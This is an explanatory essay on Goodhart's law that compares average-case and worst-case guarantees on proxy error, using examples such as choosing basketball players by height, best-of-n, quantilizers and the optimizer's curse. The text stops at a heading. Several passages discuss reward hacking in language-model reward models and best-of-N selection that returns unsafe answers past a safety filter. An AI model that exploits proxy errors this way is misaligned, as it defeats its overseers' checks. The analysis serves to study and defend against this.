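# Which Goodhart failures call for worst-case rather than average-case guarantees

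## Proxies, optimization and the two kinds of guarantee

A proxy is a measure that someone optimizes in place of the goal they care about, usually because they cannot observe the goal directly or in time. Schools treat exam scores as a proxy for learning. AI developers train language models to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Goodhart's law is the observation that such measures tend to stop tracking the goal once people optimize them. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

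The remark leaves open how bad the collapse will be and what to require of a proxy before relying on it. We can require that its error be small on average, or in every case the optimizer can reach. The second requirement protects against more but is much harder to meet, so it matters to know when the first is enough.

Take a scout who must choose basketball players from a large pool and knows only their heights. The goal, G, is playing ability. The proxy, M, is height, which the scout converts into the ability rating that men of that height have on average, so that M and G share a scale. The proxy error is M − G, and it is positive wherever height makes a player look better than he is. (Sign conventions vary: *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines its "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy.)

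Height is a very good proxy for basketball ability to begin with. According to Marginal Revolution's *What percentage of 7-footers are in the NBA?* (2012), an American man between 6'6" and 6'8" had about a 0.07% chance of playing in the National Basketball Association (NBA), while one aged 20 to 40 who was at least seven feet tall had a 17% chance, more than 200 times as high. The second figure is shaky because nobody counts seven-footers, and the estimate of fewer than 70 such men in the country comes from extrapolating a curve. But even if the ratio is several times too high, height would still be useful to a scout.

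The scout learned how height relates to ability from some population, such as the men who tried out in past seasons. The reference distribution, μ, describes that population before the scout selects by height. The players chosen by height follow the selected distribution, π, in which tall men are much more common. Optimization pressure is the strength of the shift from μ to π. A scout who turns away everyone below 6'6" applies some pressure, and one who takes only the tallest of ten thousand men applies much more.

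Designers adopt most proxies with evidence about μ and none about π. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually imagine a distribution of behavior and pick a measure that captures the goal under it. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow there because, when people drive as they typically do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. That observation doesn't cover the driving an optimizer might come up with to raise average speed.

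### Four ways for height to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a post of December 30, 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave them a formal statement. In their basic model a "regulator" cannot see G and admits only those states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold raises the selection pressure. Most of the basketball examples below appear in MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the formal version. (Readers who go back to these texts should watch the letters. The announcement has V for the goal and U for the proxy, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, has them the other way round.)

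Regressional failure comes from noise. If M equals G plus random error, an option with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also a large error in its favor. Choosing basketball players by height therefore brings in good players, but on the whole they are less good than their height suggests, and the tallest is rarely the best. In the original example, the best player was 6'3". Outlook India's *Shai Gilgeous-Alexander* (2026) reports that Gilgeous-Alexander, a guard, won the 2026 Most Valuable Player award, while the far taller Victor Wembanyama came third. The tallest player can sometimes be the best, though, and by the end of November The Ringer's *NBA First-Quarter Awards* (2026) had Wembanyama as the favorite for the next award.

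In extremal failure, the relation between M and G changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A line fitted to the height and skill of basketball players between six and seven feet tall would predict that he was the greatest player in history, and random scatter around the line does not explain so large an error. A scout who picks only among ordinary tall men may see no sign of the problem.

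Causal failure requires someone to act on the proxy. Suppose a coach notices that tall teams win and puts his players in high heels. Their measured height goes up, but they play worse because they run more slowly. Recruiting taller players would have worked. MIRI's example is a person who wants to be taller, observes that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

In adversarial failure, other people with their own goals learn what the measure is and respond to it. NBA players, for example, overstate their heights. "You lose money if you don't have these inches," the forward Georges Niang told a reporter in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The NBA wants to know the real heights of its players* (2019), after the league had ordered teams to have a physician verify every player's height. The players had to take their shoes off, according to NBC Sports' *NBA teams told they must provide precise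 height, age for each player* (2019). If a player wears heels to his own measurement, the failure is adversarial, but if the coach hands them out, it is causal.

The four failures often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, but they require different conditions. Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure requires an intervention by the person using the proxy, and adversarial failure requires a second agent. *Embedded Agency* says they also tend to appear in a rough order as optimization pressure increases, from regressional to causal, extremal and then adversarial. Testing a proxy under light pressure can therefore miss failures that appear when it is used harder. A scout who has learned to discount for noise has no reason to think that the other three problems are gone.

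*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the scheme on the grounds that regressional failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law, and that the four categories leave out several cases, many of them best described as conflicts between a principal and the agent who works for him. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts by outcome instead of mechanism. As the threshold on M rises, G may stay correlated with M among the options above it (no Goodhart effect), stop being correlated (weak), or fall on average (strong). This is a good way to record how much damage a proxy did, but it is less useful for choosing a guarantee beforehand, because an unlucky extrapolation and a deliberate fraud can both produce the strong form and need different precautions. The objection to counting regressional failure as Goodhart's law matters less for this choice, because noise makes the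 chosen players worse than their scores whatever the failure is called.

### Two guarantees

Write x for an option, here a candidate. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected proxy error under a stated distribution, usually μ:

E_μ[M(x) − G(x)] ≤ c

An average-case guarantee permits large errors if they are rare enough or if errors in the other direction cancel them. (A stricter version averages the absolute error, so errors cannot cancel.) *Embedded Agency* uses such a guarantee, a "trusted" distribution on which the average error is below c, and notes that one can have it without knowing the error of any particular option. It is also fairly easy to check by drawing a few hundred options from μ, finding their true worth, and averaging the errors.

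A worst-case guarantee bounds the error of each option separately:

M(x) − G(x) ≤ c for every x in A

Here A is a set of options, ideally all those that the optimizer can reach. This form is useful because it does not depend on π. If the optimizer's distribution stays inside A, its expected error is at most c, because no option in A has a larger error.

If M also never underrates an option in A by more than c, then maximizing the proxy over A loses at most 2c compared with maximizing the goal. A bound on the average error does not guarantee this. To prove the 2c bound, let x₁ be the option in A with the highest M and x₂ the one with the highest G. Then G(x₁) ≥ M(x₁) − c ≥ M(x₂) − c ≥ G(x₂) − 2c.

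A small example shows how far apart the two can be. The ratings in it are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Candidate | Share of μ | M, predicted from height | G, true ability | M − G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6'3" | 50% | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 6'7" | 40% | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| 7'0" | 9.9% | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| 8'11", walks with leg braces | 0.1% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the scout wants an error of at most 2 points. The expected error under μ is about 0.2, or about 1.2 using absolute values, so the proxy meets the average-case guarantee. It fails the worst-case guarantee over the whole table by 98 points. A scout who takes the tallest candidate will choose the failing row, and the team will get a player rated 0.

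Under moderate pressure, a scout who picks at random from the tallest tenth of the pool gets an average ability of 67.3, compared with 55.8 for the whole pool. But the expected error also grows to about 3 points, which is already over the limit, and a third of that error comes from one man who makes up one thousandth of the pool.

Testing would probably not have warned the scout. A trial of 100 candidates drawn from μ misses the fourth row nine times out of ten. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. They conclude that sampling works well for the average case but cannot establish the worst case. Establishing the worst case requires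 deliberately searching for failures or proving that there are none.

### Naming the set

A worst-case claim has no definite meaning until A is specified. In the table, the claim "Height predicts ability to within 2 points for every candidate" is false, but it becomes true when restricted to candidates up to seven feet tall. The restricted claim is useful if the scout considers no one taller. Anyone relying on a worst-case guarantee over A must therefore keep the optimizer inside A.

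The boundary of the set must be drawn carefully. If the 6'7" man puts on five-inch heels, he measures seven feet. His M is now 70 and his G is 59 at best, an error of at least 11 points at a height the claim seemed to cover. The scout defined the set by measured height, but in the tested pool every such measurement came from a barefoot man. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the general distinction that selection picks among states that already exist, whereas an intervention changes the state space. A set wide enough for selection may therefore be too narrow for intervention.

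Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a machine learning system err, follow a settled practice in computer security. They state a threat model, which lists their assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to falsify, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights. For images, the usual threat model allows any change up to some small distance ε. An attack that makes larger changes may show that the defense has little practical use, but it does not refute the robustness claim.

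Their standard measure of robustness also mixes the two guarantees. It takes the worst loss within distance ε of each natural picture, then averages those losses over pictures. This makes it worst-case over what an attacker does to a given picture and average-case over the pictures themselves. Someone told only that a system is "robust" cannot tell which part of the risk has been averaged.

Laidlaw and colleagues considered a definition from earlier work that bounds the difference between the proxy and the true reward by a constant at every state and action. They found that it doesn't apply to many realistic cases, because the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. An older attempt to define an "unhackable" proxy was similarly restrictive, since only the true reward itself, up to scaling, qualified. Laidlaw and colleagues instead require the proxy to correlate with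 the true reward under the behavior of a base policy, where a policy is a rule an agent uses to choose its actions. This is an average-case condition, so it doesn't limit the error in situations that the base policy never reaches.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build a worst-case guarantee on that condition. They take every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as it can under the least favorable one. Their set contains possible goals, unlike the scout's, which contains candidates. The correlation still doesn't constrain rewards in situations the reference policy never visits. The worst reward in the set is arbitrarily bad there, so their bound holds only for policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. This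 seems to be about the strongest guarantee that evidence about μ alone can support.

### What selects the errors

As the table shows, an average-case guarantee can be true and still useless, but only when something moves the choice toward the rows where the proxy is wrong. If the scout drew names at random, the man in leg braces would come up once in a thousand draws, and the average would describe the outcome correctly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads Garrabrant's categories as separating benign drift of a proxy from optimization that seeks the gap between proxy and goal. The paper also holds that the gap is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimizer's intent. That is right about whether a gap exists, but how often it leads to a bad choice depends heavily on the optimizer.

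The question for any proxy is therefore what selects the cases in which it is wrong. Chance may spread errors across the options regardless of anyone's plans. A search for high scores may leave the tested range without looking for errors. An intervention may raise the measure without advancing the goal. Or an agent that gains from the errors may seek them out.

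## How much selection an average-case guarantee can bear

A guarantee of small average error can still roughly hold when someone selects mildly by the proxy. If a scout turns away only the shortest tenth of his candidates, the remaining pool is much like the one he tested, so the error he measured is still roughly right. Under stronger selection, its accuracy depends on how much more common the selection makes the options that the proxy overrates, which a short inequality quantifies.

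### The density-ratio bound

Since errors in opposite directions can cancel, underestimates have to come out of the average first. Let e(x) be the overestimate, which equals M(x) − G(x) where that is positive and zero everywhere else. From here on, c is the average overestimate under μ:

c = E_μ[e(x)] = Σ μ(x) · e(x)

After selection, options occur with frequencies π(x) instead of μ(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(x) gives

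E_π[e(x)] = Σ π(x) · e(x) = Σ μ(x) · [π(x)/μ(x)] · e(x)

The fraction in brackets is the density ratio, the number of times more likely an option is under π than under μ. Call its largest value R. No term in the sum is negative, so putting R in place of every ratio can only make the sum larger:

E_π[e(x)] ≤ R · c

The proxy error M − G is never larger than e, so its expected value under π is at most R · c as well.

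Someone who can accept an average overestimate of t can therefore select until R reaches t/c. In the invented pool of basketball candidates, c is about 0.7 points and the scout wanted an error of at most 2, so his selection can make any candidate at most 2.9 times as common as before. Picking at random from the tallest tenth makes each of those men ten times as common, which raises the bound on the error to 7 points, although the actual error was 3.

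### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

Best-of-n draws n options from μ and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An option x can be selected only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n · μ(x). So R is at most n for any proxy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact best-of-n distribution when no two options have the same score. Let F(x) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then picks x with probability F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ. Since F(x) − F⁻(x) is μ(x), and neither F(x) nor F⁻(x) exceeds 1, this probability is at most n · μ(x), which confirms the limit. The increase is greatest for the highest-scoring options. Under best-of-100, a rare top-scoring option becomes almost 100 times as likely, a rare option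 at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, and one at the median practically disappears.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of μ, ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor introduced it in 2015 as a research fellow at MIRI, as a milder alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. Each option inside the top slice has probability μ(x)/f, and each option outside it has probability zero. (An option that straddles the cutoff gets something in between.) The largest density ratio is therefore exactly 1/f, and the bound becomes

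E_π[e(x)] ≤ c/f

Choosing from the top tenth causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as sampling from μ, and choosing from the top hundredth causes at most 100 times as much.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% have the same ceiling on R, but they select differently. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 1%, while best-of-100 picks the highest-scoring of its 100 draws. About 37% of the time, none of those draws are in the top 1%, so its pick falls outside it.

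### One average, two very different proxies

Suppose testing shows that a proxy overrates options by 0.01 on average. It might overrate every option by 0.01, which wouldn't change the option best-of-n selects. Or it might be exactly right about 9,999 options in 10,000 and overrate the remaining one by 100, in which case best-of-n would select that option whenever it appeared in the sample.

| Draws (n) | Bound, n × 0.01 | Expected error if even | Chance of drawing the bad option | Expected error if concentrated |
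| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 63% | 63 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 99.995% | 100 |

Selection does no harm at any n if the error is spread evenly across options. If the error is concentrated in one bad option, best-of-100 comes within half a percent of the bound. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% reaches the bound exactly, because the bad option makes up one hundredth of that slice.

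The bound in the last row is useless because it allows an expected error of 1,000 when no option has an error above 100. Anyone who knows that the proxy can't overrate anything by more than 100 should use that worst-case figure from n = 10,000 onward. In general, an average-case guarantee adds information only while R is smaller than the largest possible error divided by c. If R grows without limit, so does R · c, and only a worst-case guarantee can still limit the error. This happens immediately if the optimizer can reach options that never occur under μ. The scout's barefoot pool included no men in five-inch heels, so the density ratio for such a man is infinite, and no value of c above zero limits the error he can cause.

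The concentrated case is close to how people use language models. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common setup in which a model generates N answers, a safety model discards those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model selects the best of the rest. Suppose that 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe answer. The chance of returning one is then about 63% when N is 100 and 99% when N is 500. They also construct cases in which the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small. If the bad answers make up a fraction ε of the total, generating a number of answers proportional to 1/ε is still enough to return a bad one with high probability.

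### A gentler bound for light-tailed error

The density-ratio bound has to allow for a single enormous error because it assumes nothing about the size of errors, only their average. Selection does less harm if large errors are as rare as they are in a normal distribution. Formally, the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number λ,

E_μ[exp(λ · (error − average error))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

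A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. Under it,

E_π[M − G] − E_μ[M − G] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

where KL is the KL divergence of π from μ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states the result for the reward, but the argument works equally well for the error. It starts from a standard inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, that for any function h

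E_π[h] ≤ KL + log E_μ[exp(h)]

Let h be λ times the error's deviation from its average under μ. By the sub-Gaussian condition, the right-hand side is at most KL + λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ shows that the rise in expected error is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This holds for every positive λ, and choosing λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, which minimizes the expression, gives the bound.

For best-of-n, KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 100 that is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), so the expected error rises by at most 2.7σ. With n = 10,000 it is 8.2 nats, and the error rises by at most 4.1σ. Taking a hundred times as many draws multiplies the density-ratio bound by 100 but adds only 1.4σ to this limit. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. An upper bound is enough for a guarantee, but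 this one can be loose. If a model has just two equally likely answers, for example, KL never exceeds 0.69 nats however many draws one takes.

The difficulty is in choosing σ, which can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error. In the concentrated example, the standard deviation is 1, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 23. With σ set to 1, the formula would guarantee that best-of-10,000 raises the expected error by at most about 4, when it actually raises it by 63. An estimate from a sample that missed the bad option would put σ at zero. Whether the tails are light depends on the rarest options, so a claim that they are has to rest on some understanding of how the errors arise, such as from ordinary measurement noise. If the error is heavy-tailed, no σ is large enough, and a limit on KL may give no protection.

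*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound based on the mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight than c does. Up to a constant, the expected error under π is at most √(C · E_μ[error²]), where C is the average density ratio under π instead of the largest. Mroueh's figures for best-of-n imply that C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. In the concentrated example the mean squared error is 1, so this bound is about 7 at 100 draws, much worse than the density-ratio bound of 1. At 10,000 draws it is 71, which is better than the density-ratio bound of 100 and fairly close to the true 63. Where the assumptions of all these bounds hold, one can compute each and use the smallest.

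### An average assumption with a worst-case placement

The quantilizer's guarantee is part average-case and part worst-case. It assumes only a limit on the average error under μ, and protects against the worst way that error could be spread over the options. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems as a game in which the designer chooses a strategy π and an adversary then chooses the errors, subject to the limit on their average under μ.

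The adversary's best reply is to choose the option x whose frequency has risen by the largest factor, overestimate its value by c/μ(x), and make the proxy exact everywhere else. The average overestimate is still c under μ, but it is R · c under π, so no one can improve on the density-ratio bound without further assumptions. The designer can only cap R and maximize the expected proxy score under that cap. To do so, he starts with the highest-scoring option and gives each one R times its old frequency until the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a quantilizer with f = 1/R.

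It follows that a quantilizer guarantees an expected G of at least its expected M minus c/f. For the invented basketball pool, where c is 0.698, the figures are:

| Share of pool kept (f) | Expected M | Guaranteed G (M − c/f) | Actual G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 56.0 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| 50% | 62.1 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| 10% | 70.3 | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| 1% | 73.0 | 3.2 | 61.2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −598 | 0 |

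A scout who knows only M, μ and c should keep the tallest tenth. Keeping 1% instead of 10% raises the proxy score by less than three points but lowers the guaranteed rating by sixty. At 0.1%, the guaranteed rating is far below the bottom of the scale, so the guarantee is useless.

The best f depends on how quickly the proxy score rises. *When to use quantilization*, an informal account of the same framework, points out that if M is nearly flat across the pool, a designer gains little by departing from μ and should sample from it. If c is zero, the designer can maximize over the options that occur under μ. The post also warns about rules that look cautious but always choose one action, for example by maximizing the proxy plus a bonus for being common under μ. Where actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under μ, so its density ratio is infinite and the guarantee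 no longer holds.

All this depends on c being an average of overestimates. If the designer knows only the average of the signed error, large underestimates elsewhere can cancel out any amount of overestimation. Carey proves that when G can differ from M without limit in both directions, no quantilizer with f below 1 has any guarantee, and only sampling from μ does. He also considers the case where G can exceed M by any amount but fall short of it by at most a fixed amount, which amounts to a worst-case guarantee on every option. Either maximizing M or sampling from μ then gives the best guarantee, so quantilizing is again the wrong choice.

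His experiments gave mixed results. He collected human play in three simulated tasks, gave each task a flawed proxy, and trained quantilizers, networks that imitate the fraction of the demonstrations scoring highest on the proxy. In a hopping task, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward. Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and did worse on the true measure than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the human play only in the hopping task, where it kept the top 1%. In the other two tasks, quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The theorems cover an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few hundred recorded games only approximates one.

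Another objection is that someone who understood the proxy's errors wouldn't need soft optimization (selecting less hard than one could). The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project on soft optimization, concludes that an agent with correct beliefs about the error should just maximize the expected value of G. That seems right, but the agent would need a full distribution of errors for every option, including those far from any data, whereas a quantilizer needs only a single number. The team also found that Goodhart's law returns when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

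### Separating the search from the pressure

In best-of-n, n sets both how widely one searches and how hard one selects. Huang and colleagues bound how far the method can fall short of a good comparison policy. One term of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and another grows as √n times the root-mean-square error of the reward model. They also construct cases in which the actual loss grows that way. The best n depends on quantities the user generally doesn't know and may differ from one prompt to the next.

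Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives an answer zero weight below a cutoff score and a weight that rises linearly above it. A separate setting, β, caps the density ratio at roughly the range of possible scores divided by β. Further draws then bring the result closer to the intended distribution without adding selection pressure, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as computing power grows. By contrast, the usual KL penalty makes an answer's weight rise exponentially with its score. The average logarithm of the density ratio can then stay modest even when the ratio is enormous for a few answers, which are the ones where a concentrated error would do the most harm.

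Two other papers propose different ways to limit selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the selection strength at which to stop, and a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a version of best-of-n designed to protect the privacy of the people whose judgments trained the reward model. When errors are normally distributed, the expected error of its chosen answer levels off at a finite value as n grows, whereas under plain best-of-n it grows without bound. However, the chosen answer's proxy score also stops improving beyond a certain point.

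Wachi and colleagues point out a limit of any such ceiling. In their pipeline, staying close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter limits how much the reward model can multiply the unsafe ones among them. It doesn't reduce the number that were there to begin with, so R · c is small only if c is already small. They also found that with some reward models, softer selection was no safer than best-of-n.

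### Where μ and c come from

For a quantilizer, μ has to be a distribution that someone trusts. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post that develops Taylor's idea, proposes using a model that imitates humans, or more generally any source of plans whose outcomes people can evaluate. The source must also produce good plans reasonably often. If one human plan in a million would solve the problem, a quantilizer has to keep about the top millionth to find it reliably, and the bound on the overestimate becomes a million times c. Quantilizing is therefore best suited to tasks where people already do fairly well and doing somewhat better would be enough.

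Even ordinary actions can have large hidden effects. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when typical actions under μ tend to have very high or very low value, since c is then large even before any selection. There is also the problem of building one. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open question.

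The estimate of c is unreliable too, because a sample from μ can easily miss a rare, large error, as the scout's trial probably would have. A tester needs an upper limit on c that allows for what the sample may have missed. If he knows that no overestimate exceeds 100, about 30,000 draws without an overestimate would let him say with 95% confidence that c is at most 0.01. Without some cap on the error, no number of such draws would be enough. So the average-case guarantee depends on a rough worst-case one, though the cap can be high if samples are easy to get.

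*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing f with limits of this kind, which machine learning researchers call generalization bounds. A tighter bound on the proxy's error would allow stronger selection. Bounds derived without held-out test data can be very loose. The post cites one that puts a handwritten-digit classifier's error at no more than about 16%, when the real error is about 1.8%. A c that is nine times too high cuts the permitted selection by a factor of nine.

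The best strategy also depends on the form of the bound. When the bound limits the average distance between proxy and goal, the best strategy is always a quantilizer. The post uses a different measure, based on how much probability the agent's beliefs assign to the true value. Under that measure, the best strategy sometimes also excludes the very top of the range, where the estimates are noisiest. A reader replied that almost every way of restraining an optimizer is optimal against some set of possible errors, so one has to choose which set to guard against. This is a fair point, and it applies to quantilizers too. Their set contains every pattern of overestimates with a small average, which is the natural choice for someone who knows only the average.

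### Many mild choices

A guarantee for one decision can fail over a long series of them. Suppose an agent acts ten times, each time picking at random from the top tenth of actions. If each action does its harm separately, the expected total is at most ten times what ten draws from μ would have produced. But actions can also do harm in combination. For example, a trading program might place orders that are harmless individually but crash the market together. A particular sequence of ten top-tenth actions is 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under μ, so the bound on the expected harm from such sequences is 10¹⁰ times the average under μ.

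*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the case of separate harms to problems in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. For harms that depend on the combination of actions, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes quantilizing over whole plans instead of single actions. This restores the bound of c/f but leaves little room for selection at each step. A selection factor of 10 over a ten-action plan averages only 1.26 per action.

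Developers can compound selection in the same way, even if no single system acts repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues mention that the makers of the language model Llama 2 fine-tuned it on answers chosen by best-of-n. Suppose a developer trains a model to reproduce the results of best-of-100, then applies best-of-100 to the new model with the same proxy. Each round is fairly mild, but the two together are exactly equivalent to best-of-10,000 on the original model. In the concentrated example, the chance of getting the bad option rises from 1% after the first round to 63% after the second. A developer who still relies on the c measured before the first round will be wrong about the second by a factor of up to 100.

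## Regressional failure: correcting for noise, and when noise has heavy tails

The density-ratio bound allows for the worst possible placement of a proxy's errors, which is more pessimistic than random noise requires. If each score is the true value plus an independent random error, one can often calculate how much selection will inflate the scores and subtract that amount beforehand.

### Shrinking a noisy score

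Suppose that M = G + noise, that G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and that the noise averages zero. An option with score m then has an expected goal value of

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is the slope of the line that best predicts G from M, Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Independent noise adds to the variance of M but not to its covariance with G, so the numerator is Var(G). When G and the noise are both normal, the line gives the exact expected value of G at every score, however extreme. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that the formula also holds approximately for other noise if G is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range.

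Let G have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 0.25. The factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so a score of 3 means an expected goal value of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is, on average, noise. Picking the best of 100 draws gives an average score of 2.80 and an average goal value of 2.24, while picking the best of 10,000 gives 4.31 and 3.45. The error grows as selection gets stronger, but it stays at a fifth of the score, and the goal keeps rising. Two variances measured under μ are enough to predict the error at any strength of selection, so average-case treatment works here.

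The top-scoring option is still the best choice, because every score shrinks toward the same mean by the same factor and the order doesn't change. Another option may turn out better, but none has a higher expected value. The correction matters when the decision depends on the size of the score as well as the ranking. For example, an option that scores 3 looks worth buying at a price of 2.6, but its expected value is below that.

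### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) attributes slow checkout lanes and dull second dates to the same mechanism.

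The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their simulation. The table gives their figures for three options, with the gap between neighboring true values measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap | Expected disappointment | As first published | Chance of picking the best option |
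| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

When the gap is 1, the decision maker usually picks the right option but still overestimates the value of his pick by about half a standard deviation.

Unbiased estimates can still lead to disappointment. An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of an option would average out to its true value, but the decision maker has to infer the true value from the estimate. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to state a prior (a distribution for the true values before anyone sees the estimates), update it by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by their resulting expected values. If the prior and the noise model are right, the average disappointment is then zero, because the choice depends only on the estimates, and the chosen option's expected value given those estimates is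 the number the decision maker has already calculated. For normal noise, that number is the shrunken score.

A second measure gives an unbiased estimate without any of this. Suppose M₂ equals G plus noise that is independent of the noise in M. Choosing by M doesn't favor options whose error on M₂ is positive, so options that scored 3 on M will average 2.4 on M₂. The second measure can also supply the shrinkage factor. Across unselected options, the two scores have only G in common, so their covariance is Var(G). Dividing it by Var(M) gives 0.8, even though nobody has observed G. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they choose a model by its score on one set of data and report its score on another.

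The second score stays unbiased only until someone uses it to select, and its errors must be independent of the first score's. If a scout measures a player's height twice in the same thick-soled shoes, both measurements include the same error, so the second does not reveal it.

### Options with unequal noise

Ignoring shrinkage can lead to the wrong choice when some options are noisier than others. Suppose a raffle winner picks the prize with the highest estimated value. One prize is a book worth 10, and his estimate of it has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, and his estimates of them have noise with a standard deviation of 4. A widget's estimate exceeds 10 only if its noise exceeds 2.25 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1.2%. The chance that at least one widget's estimate exceeds 10 is about 12% with 10 widgets and about 71% with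 100. Allowing for noise in the book's estimate as well, he picks a widget about 68% of the time when there are 100, and this chance rises as more widgets are added.

Shrinking each score according to its own noise corrects this. Suppose he expects prizes to be worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. He then multiplies each score's distance from 1 by a factor, which is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, for a book and 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, for a widget. A book that scores 10 shrinks to 9.1. The best of 100 widgets scores about 11 on average and shrinks to 4.6. A widget would have to score 23.5 to overtake the book. Even allowing for noise that lowers the book's score, he now takes a widget only about once in ten thousand raffles.

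Donors face the same choice when they compare a well-studied charity with a speculative project whose estimated value is enormous and very uncertain. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* pointed out that the correction can change the decision when some estimates are noisier than others, whereas with equal noise it only lowers expectations. Shrinkage is also practical on a large scale. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describes a version simple enough for a company's production systems. In simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, it removed more bias than existing methods, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong.

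### Calibration, and a prior that contains the truth

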